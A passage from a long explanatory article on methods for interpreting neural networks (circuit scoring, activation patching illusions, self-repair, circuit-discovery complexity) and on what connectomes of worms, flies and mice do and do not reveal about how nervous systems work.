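Such networks may well contain more unfamiliar material. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could recover human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may discard information that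 the network no longer needs to choose a move.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

In biology, researchers can check an idea from a network against new measurements. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The model can detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, loose DNA fragments found in blood. But according to a Goodfire customer story, the model could have been using any of a huge number of signals, and Prima Mente needed a shorter list before it could test any of them in experiments.

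In January 2026, Goodfire reported that Pleiades was using the lengths of the fragments, which the company's researchers described as a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's. To test this, they trained a much simpler model on features of fragment length alone. It had an AUROC of 0.78, which means that it scores a randomly chosen person with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

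This is some evidence from outside Pleiades, because the simple model can find the signal in the blood data without the larger network. But it is early evidence from what Goodfire calls a pilot study, and a difference in fragment length could come from something other than the disease, such as the patients' ages or how clinics handled the samples. Measurements by an independent group on new patients would be stronger confirmation.

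The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate in clinical cohorts, or 97% when combined with protein biomarkers. Those figures are for the whole model, which may use many signals, so they don't confirm that fragment length is a reliable biomarker.

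## How are proposed mechanisms tested, and why is complete access not enough?

Measurements on new patients could confirm that fragment length is linked to Alzheimer's disease, but only experiments on the network can show whether Pleiades relies on that link. Hu and colleagues classify claims about a network's internals by strength, because people often use evidence for a weak claim to support a stronger one.

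| Claim | Test it needs | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from activations | A linear probe finds "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT |
| The network uses it | Change only that information and check whether the output changes to match | Flipping a disc on the internal board changes the predicted moves |
| A part plays a stated role | Work out from the role what should change and what should not, then intervene | Suppressing the features for a final 6 spoils a sum's last digit but mostly spares its size |
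| The parts fit an organisation that holds across conditions | Intervene on the connections, measure the quantities in between, and repeat on other inputs or networks | Separately trained networks add with different frequencies but usually arrange the numbers in circles |

The third step is the easiest to skip. If deleting a part makes the network's answer wrong, the part might compute something, pass along a result from elsewhere, or supply a constant that later parts depend on. Specifying the part's role leads to predictions that can fail, and testing them rules out some of these possibilities. One such prediction about how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition failed.

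Hu and colleagues also treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or an attention head, as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. A finding may replicate for one unit but not another. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes while different components carried it out. Activation patching can also give different results when researchers change how they corrupt the input or score the output.

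### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a circuit and applied them to the one GPT-2 small uses to predict "Mary" rather than "John". Let $F$ be the average amount by which the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, $K$ any set of parts within the circuit, and $C\setminus K$ the circuit without those parts.

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small.
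- Completeness requires the two to stay alike under damage, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$.
- Minimality requires every part to earn its place. For each part $v$ there should be some $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference.

The test replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

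The circuit did fairly well on faithfulness. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two still performed similarly. But when they chose heads one at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. These sets of heads mixed several classes and had no obvious interpretation. In the minimality test, every part of the circuit made a difference of at least 1% of the original lead.

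Testing only for faithfulness would have favoured a worse explanation. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's lead for the right name, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46. But the simpler circuit was much easier to show to be incomplete, since removing a class of heads often made it fail when the model still performed the task.

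Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model detects which name appears twice, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, so the test supports duplicate detection more than it supports the account of what individual heads do.

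A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares scores for automatically discovered circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on a variant labelled "filler" scored 0.33 on the ordinary two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. Scores this low may reflect a poor search method or too small a circuit, but the differences between them show why researchers should test a circuit on variants before describing it as the mechanism for a task.

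### Practising on a known answer

These scores measure how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. To find out whether a method recovers the right algorithm, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can apply a method to those weights and compare the result with the program. However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits, partly addresses this problem because its networks have more natural weights.

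Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had already tested neuroscience's standard methods in a similar way, using a simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console. They knew every connection among its 3,510 transistors and could record every voltage. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

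They first disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling 1,565 of the 3,510 transistors made no difference, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two of the games, because they carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game needed and another did not. An investigator could wrongly conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

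The other methods produced similarly suggestive results:

- Some transistors switched on at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types, but physically the chip has only one type.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms resembling those of a brain. They were by-products of the computation.
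- A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some real connections and missed others.
- A method that compressed all the activity into six signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

None of this revealed what an engineering student learns about the chip. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses it to control units that store or combine numbers. Those units are made of smaller circuits, such as adders, which are made of logic gates.

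The study is strong evidence that a complete wiring diagram, complete recordings and single deletions aren't enough to explain how a system works. It is weaker evidence against the methods used on neural networks, because Jonas and Kording didn't copy a stored number from one program's run into another's, or edit a circuit and predict the result. They also point out that starting a game involves many operations at once, and that deletions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. People understand this chip, so the failure came from the choice of experiments and analyses.

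### A patch that works in the wrong place

Activation patching makes more specific predictions than deletion does, but a successful patch can still point to the wrong place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply copies its input, $x$, to its output. It has three hidden units and no nonlinearity:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

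The first unit holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would affect the output. The third carries the input to the output.

Researchers often patch a direction instead of a whole unit, copying only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. Suppose they choose the direction halfway between the first two units, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The network is processing an input of 1, which gives $h=(1,0,1)$, and the patch comes from an input of 3, which gives $h=(3,0,3)$. The two activations differ by $2/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(1,1,0)$. The hidden units become $(2,1,1)$, and the output is $2\times1+1=3$.

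That is exactly the output for the other input, but the patch produced it without changing the third unit. It used a difference in the first unit, which normally affects nothing, to activate the second, which is normally silent. The matching output alone would suggest that the patch had found where the network represents $x$. Makelov and colleagues note that choosing different axes for this small layer could swap the labels "real" and "illusory". They argue that this isn't an option in their language-model examples, where changing the axes would have to mix activations from different components.

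Researchers used an optimisation method to find one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small that would make the model act as though the two names in the prompt had appeared in the opposite order. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire activation increased the lead by 8%. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

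They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the test. It lies between the heads that send the signal about name order and the heads that receive it. Patching it reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. With the disconnected part removed, patching still reduced the lead by 127.5%.

This check is useful for any direction in an MLP, especially one that an optimiser found by searching for an effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues think that patches in the residual stream are less vulnerable, which would make the edits to Othello-GPT's board representation more trustworthy. They also show that some methods for editing a fact in a model's weights can work through the same kind of dormant pathway. This could explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

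### When other parts compensate

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant when other parts take over its work. In GPT-2 small, removing all three of the main heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead over the wrong one by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups.

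McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, and some MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less.

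In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit changed when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair across several model families and sizes. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

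One cause doesn't involve any backup part. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, $S$. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer of the models that Rushing and Nanda use to explain this, the change in the logit is

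$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for around 30% of the repair of direct effects.

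Weaker suppression can also cause repair. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of a name that earlier heads have copied. When the earlier heads are removed, these heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the name task to two such heads. They perform their usual function with less input, so calling them backups would be misleading.

Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reversed the contribution of the layer just before. The contributions of such neighbours had an average similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Contributions from layers further apart were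 mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

The correction was absent early in training and developed as the models learned. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the earlier layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction. A feature found in one layer may also be temporary, because the next layer removes it. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the correction can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

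A small effect from ablating one part of a network is poor evidence that the part does nothing, because other parts may compensate for its loss. Removing several parts together can reveal this compensation, as can measuring how later parts respond.

### Readable features from random weights

Another problem with autoencoders is that people can mistake a readable feature for one the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens in a passage had been marked.

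The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings and overlapped in the largest model. The test could still detect nonsense, since the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise.

A likely reason is that text already has structure. For example, the word "river" is rare, and even a random network starts from the same vector each time it appears. If the random layers preserve enough of that pattern, an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for "river" even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random layers could preserve such structure, and perhaps add to it, but they did not determine the cause.

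Another of their measures did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. In random models, they mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier work on small models had found a clear difference in the description scores, so these scores seem to distinguish trained from random models less well as the models get larger.

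The features of trained models can still be real despite these results. Researchers can change a feature in a trained model and test the effect on its output, whereas a random network has no useful predictions to explain. But a high average description score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found learned computation. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would show how much of the score could be obtained without training.

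### How hard is it to find the right circuit?

Even with better experiments, researchers would still have to decide which parts of a network to test. A network with 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ possible subsets of neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method could avoid searching through them all.

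Proofs show that for many kinds of circuit, no efficient method works on every network, given the standard assumption that P does not equal NP. One example is finding a circuit below a chosen size that gives the same answer as the network on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but the time needed to find one can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, or when an approximately smallest circuit would be enough. It becomes harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

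It is easy to find a circuit that meets a weaker standard, where the neurons are enough to produce the network's answer and at least one of them is essential. A researcher can remove neurons from the whole network one at a time until the answer changes, then take the set that was left just before the change. Many neurons in that set may not be essential. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automatic methods find roughly this kind of circuit, which would explain why their results often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

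These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier to analyze than they suggest. The results cover every network that someone could construct, including ones designed to encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce networks like those. Many practical problems are hard in the worst case but manageable in the cases people care about. Adolfi and colleagues show that some single-input versions can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist. They also accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the analysis easier, although they think the evidence so far is against it.

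That evidence consists largely of existing methods disagreeing or finding unfaithful circuits, which could be due to flaws in those methods. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. The handwritten curve circuit was a good test of the explanation even though nobody showed that it was as small as possible. The proofs give a better reason to doubt that a fully automatic method could always find the best circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

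### Two explanations for one network

Even an unlimited search might return more than one answer. Suppose a network contains both of the earlier solutions to XOR:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$
$$h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$
$$y=(h_1-2h_2)+(h_3+h_4)$$

The network answers "yes" if $y$ is greater than ½. One investigator sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero and finds that the remaining pair gives all four correct answers, and that removing either of the two causes a mistake. The investigator concludes that the network counts the ones and cancels the result when there are two. Another investigator keeps only $h_3$ and $h_4$, also gets all four correct answers, and concludes that the network detects the two ways the inputs can differ, without counting.

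Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and neither contains an unnecessary component. The completeness test reveals the mistake, because the network still works after either investigator deletes their proposed circuit. If they instead deleted one neuron at a time, only $h_2$ would seem to matter, because removing $h_1$, $h_3$ or $h_4$ alone changes none of the answers.

Finding the right parts may still leave their roles uncertain. Take $h_1$ and $h_2$ on their own. $h_1$ may count the ones, or it may compute "or", in which case the difference between its values 1 and 2 means nothing. On the second reading, $h_2$ computes "and", and the network says "yes" when "or" is true and "and" is false. Real inputs give $h_1$ a value of 0, 1 or 2 and $h_2$ a value of 0 or 1. Even if an investigator patches in all six combinations, both readings correctly predict the network's yes-or-no answer every time.

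The raw output distinguishes counting from "or". With $h_2$ at 0, changing $h_1$ from 1 to 2 raises $y$ from 1 to 2, which fits counting better. But if the rest of a larger network used only the yes-or-no answer, this difference would have no further effect, and it isn't clear that either reading would be more correct.

Larger networks offer many more places where a proposed algorithm might seem to fit. Some researchers isolate a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for activations that match it. With either approach, researchers can stop at the first explanation that passes their tests. The dispute over whether networks combine rearrangements by multiplying matrices or by using cosets shows that this happens. Researchers could reduce the risk by stating the rival explanation in advance and choosing an intervention whose result would differ depending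 on which explanation is correct.

### Is a complete account worth pursuing?

In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that complex systems often can't be explained in terms of their parts in a way a person could understand, and that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use. They preferred a top-down approach, which starts with representations spread across many neurons and studies how these relate to behaviour.

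Olah replied to Lillicrap and Kording that an explanation can be very long if each piece is understandable. That answers only part of this objection, because someone still has to produce all the pieces and work out how they interact. But top-down explanations also need the tests in this section. For example, a direction that represents honesty may be readable from the model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, and changing that direction may affect behavior through a pathway that is normally inactive.

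Other researchers turned to narrower goals because of disappointing results with autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommended choosing practical problems, measuring progress on them, and trying simple methods first, rather than aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious aim at about the same time.

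By late 2026, the new work on neurons had reduced some of the pessimism. If AI agents can write the descriptions, as they did for Goodfire, the length of an explanation is less of an obstacle. But the new evidence is mostly about individual parts, and accounts of how the parts work together have improved less. Even subject-verb agreement involved too many connections for anyone to read.

How complete an account needs to be depends on its purpose. Researchers showed that recognising a test affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour without mapping the whole model. Showing that a model has no other way to produce a behaviour is much harder because it requires a complete account, and the 26-head circuit for choosing between two names failed the strictest test of completeness.

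## How does studying a biological circuit differ?

An animal's circuits keep adapting during an experiment, whereas a researcher who patches an activation in GPT-2 can be sure that the rest of the network is the same as it was a minute earlier. Olah's list of the advantages of studying artificial networks covers several of the differences below, though biologists have advantages of their own.

| | Trained artificial network | Animal's nervous system |
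|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every activation, on any input | Nearly all the cells in a worm's head, but a small share of those in a mouse's brain |
| Wiring | All of it | Complete maps for the worm and the adult fruit fly, and for small pieces of mammalian brain |
| Connection strengths | Every weight, exactly | Rough estimates, mostly from counting synapses |
| Intervention | Any change to any part, with the option of holding other parts fixed | Drugs, light and lesions, to which the rest of the brain reacts |
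| Repeatability | The same weights and practically the same result in any laboratory | Results that vary between trials and between animals |
| Training objective | A formula that the developers wrote | Unknown, so researchers guess what a circuit is for |
| Development | Checkpoints and retraining, if the developers release what this requires | Animals that grow up once, with no way to rewind them |

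### Recording and stimulating living cells

Most biological neurons signal with spikes, voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond that electrodes can detect directly. A Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle, records from 384 sites at once and typically picks up spikes from a few hundred cells.

Microscopes can follow many more neurons. Biologists breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and then film the glow. In 2021, Demas and colleagues filmed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, but at only about two images per second. A cell can fire many times between two images, so the film doesn't show which cells fired first, which is often the best clue to which ones drove the others.

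Biologists use optogenetics to control cells. They give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, and light then makes those cells fire or keeps them quiet, depending on the protein. This is the nearest equivalent to overwriting an activation, but the experimenter sets the brightness of the light, not the cell's exact response.

These tools have improved faster than the methods for interpreting their data. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisits predictions from 2014 and finds that atlases, tools and models have improved but analysis methods have changed little, with one conspicuous exception.

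### The maps that exist

To make a connectome, researchers cut a nervous system into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing and people correct it. For the male fruit fly, this took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

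| Animal | Neurons | Part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Adult female fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 | Brain |
| Adult male fruit fly, 2026 | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse, 2025 | About 84,000 | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |

A fly's nerve cord does roughly what our spinal cord does. The male map is the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a path from the eyes to the legs.

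The MICrONS consortium's map of mouse cortex has about half a billion synapses. It covers only a tiny part of a brain with roughly 70 million neurons, and many of its connections lead out of the mapped cube of tissue to unmapped cells. But before slicing the tissue, the researchers filmed the activity of about 75,000 cells while the mouse watched videos. That gives them activity and wiring from the same animal, which is rare. For example, the male fly map from Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* project describes a single fly, and biologists have to compare it with recordings from other flies.

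A connectome is essentially a table whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. It looks like a weight matrix, but it lacks the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells on either side (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Some versions also give each connection a sign, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, but the sign is often a prediction.

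### Signals missing from the worm's map

The worm is the best animal for finding out how much these omissions matter, because its neurons and most of its wiring are the same from one individual to the next. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* called such a wiring diagram probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this by stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time with a laser. They stimulated each cell for a third or half of a second, filmed the rest of the head, and moved to another cell every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 pairs, or 66% of all possible pairs. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating the first cell reliably changed the activity of the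 second.

They then simulated the same experiment using synapse counts from the connectome and signs estimated from gene expression. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses badly. Its $R^2$ was below zero, meaning that its predictions were worse than always predicting the average. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, while some pairs with almost no predicted response had a strong one.

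Wrong strengths and signs could explain this, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to their measurements, using only the connections in the map. The predictions improved but remained poor.

Part of the remaining error comes from signals that don't use synapses. A neuron can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In real worms, all three responded strongly. The only short routes to them through the wiring depend on single synapses that appear in just one of four mapped worms. All three have receptors for peptides that RID releases, and their responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release.

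A search for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants. Peptides can even make one neuron's effect on another the opposite of what the anatomy suggests. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it uses peptides to excite AIY instead.

Peptides can't be the whole explanation, because the wiring also predicted the mutants' responses poorly, though better than it predicted those of normal worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. The worms were far from their natural state too, because the researchers had immobilised them and added genes that slowed the strain's crawling to about a seventh of normal speed. But the evidence about RID doesn't depend on the simulation, and neither does the lack of response in some directly connected pairs. Drifting peptides may matter less in large brains,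 where they have further to travel.

The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Other groups have taken up this approach. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* fits a model to whole-brain recordings, then activates one simulated neuron at a time to see how the others respond. Models built from wiring alone are still useful for some questions, but *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* acknowledges that its simulations leave out signalling outside synapses.

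### Simulating a fly's brain

A fly has several hundred times as many neurons as a worm, so we might expect a simulation based on wiring to do even worse. In some circuits it does surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons in the female brain with very simple rules:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

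Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ and $g_i$ is the input it has recently received. The voltage drifts back towards its resting level of −52 millivolts with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Whenever neuron $j$ fires, it changes the input of every neuron it connects to:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i+0.275\,s_j\,n_{ji}$$

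where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses and $s_j$ is +1 or −1, depending on the chemical transmitter that neuron $j$ is predicted to use. The number 0.275, in millivolts, is the model's only free parameter, and it is the same for every synapse in the brain. With these values, a resting neuron needs about 162 excitatory synapses to act at the same moment before it fires. A hundred would raise its voltage by only 4.3 of the 7 millivolts required.

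The researchers tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the simulated sugar sensors made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They also activated 106 types of neuron with light in real flies. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make MN9 fire, and ten did. Four of the 95 types it had ruled out also moved the proboscis, so it was right about 101 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time, so the model's success in picking out ten of the 14 effective types is better evidence than its overall accuracy. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Without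 this screen, the figure was 84%.

Some of those predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and both predictions were correct.

Looking up a connection in the table isn't always enough to predict its effect. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, form 103 and 78 synapses with a neuron that triggers grooming. Despite the similar counts, the model predicted that only JO-CE would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed it. In the model, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to the same target. Silencing those three in the model let JO-F activate the target, but nobody had tried this in a fly.

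The failures are just as informative:

- A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not simulated ones. It probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one that is already silent has no effect.
- A neuron called Usnea matters for feeding, but the model missed it. Blocking a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which suggests that it signals with peptides, as RID does in the worm.

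The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, the shapes of cells, and internal states such as hunger. Its successes come from circuits with a clear sensory input and an easily measured movement, so they don't show that the whole simulated brain behaves like a fly's.

Another approach uses training to fill in what the connectome lacks. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects in videos. The activity it predicted for each neuron matched recordings from flies. The researchers had to guess the circuit's purpose because nobody knows its actual objective. This approach also needs more adjustable numbers than the feeding model. Shiu and colleagues count 734 in one model of this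 type.

In November 2026, the same group presented a version with a body. They connected the nerve cord's motor neurons to the 96 muscles that move a digital fly's legs, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that send signals to the brain. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that in live flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn. Outside scientists were still waiting for the group to release the model.

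After the release of the male connectome in September 2026, widely seen videos on social media showed a "fly brain" playing the computer games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that in most, the connectome did not carry signals all the way from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned one track and barely used its visual input. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behavior. Nobody has uploaded a fly, as Mineault puts it, and getting an intact connectome to complete the loop from sensation to movement remains a research problem.

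### Why the same wiring can behave differently

Suppose a neuron has a connection back to itself, and $x$ is how far its activity is above or below its usual level. At each step,

$$x_{t+1}=w\,x_t$$

The wiring diagram shows one loop, but the behaviour depends on $w$:

| Strength $w$ | Activity at successive steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Forgets its input |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | Remembers its input |
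| −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Oscillates |

Knowing the transmitter would distinguish the oscillating circuit from the other two. To tell the memory circuit from the one that forgets, we would need the connection strength, which a synapse count indicates only roughly. Small errors in strength can add up in the same way in a large network with many loops. This is partly why a complete map can leave the dynamics undetermined.

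The reverse also happens, with different strengths producing the same behaviour. Split the loop between two neurons, so that the first drives the second with strength $a$ and the second inhibits the first with strength $b$. The first neuron then follows

$$x_{t+1}=-ab\,x_t$$

The circuit oscillates steadily whenever $ab=1$. One animal might have $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, and another $a=0.5$ and $b=2$. Someone who recorded only the first neuron couldn't tell them apart. If heat or a drug then lowered $a$ by 0.25 in both, the first animal's rhythm would shrink by an eighth at each step, and the second's by half. Averaging the two animals would also be a mistake, because it gives $a=b=1.25$. The product is then about 1.6, so the "typical" circuit's oscillations would keep growing, unlike either animal's.

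A real example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of bursts that helps to filter food. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, all with the same wiring but with different synaptic strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 versions (2%) closely matched the real rhythm, though their parameters often differed greatly from one another.

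The ganglion also changes its behaviour without rewiring, because chemicals called neuromodulators alter how strongly its connections act. Randi and colleagues describe this as strengthening or selecting some connections from a menu of possible circuits. The wiring diagram shows all the possible circuits but not which one is in use. Citing work on the worm and on this ganglion, Shiu and colleagues conclude that connectivity "constrains, but does not dictate" a circuit's mechanism.

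Artificial networks can also produce the same behaviour with different parameters, like the networks that used different frequencies to add numbers. But an investigator can read the parameters of each network, and so never has to average across networks. Biologists often combine measurements from many animals because they can't get them all from one.

### Losing a song and recovering it

Interventions should help where wiring is ambiguous, but their results can be hard to interpret in a brain. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this with zebra finches. An adult male sings a song it learned when young and repeats it almost identically. A brain region called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller region, Nif, sends excitatory input to HVC.

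When the researchers silenced Nif in five birds with a drug, the birds still sang, usually within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or the song of adults that have lost HVC. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not explain the change. These results suggested that Nif helps to produce the song, but when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, their songs were close to normal by the time they resumed singing two days later.

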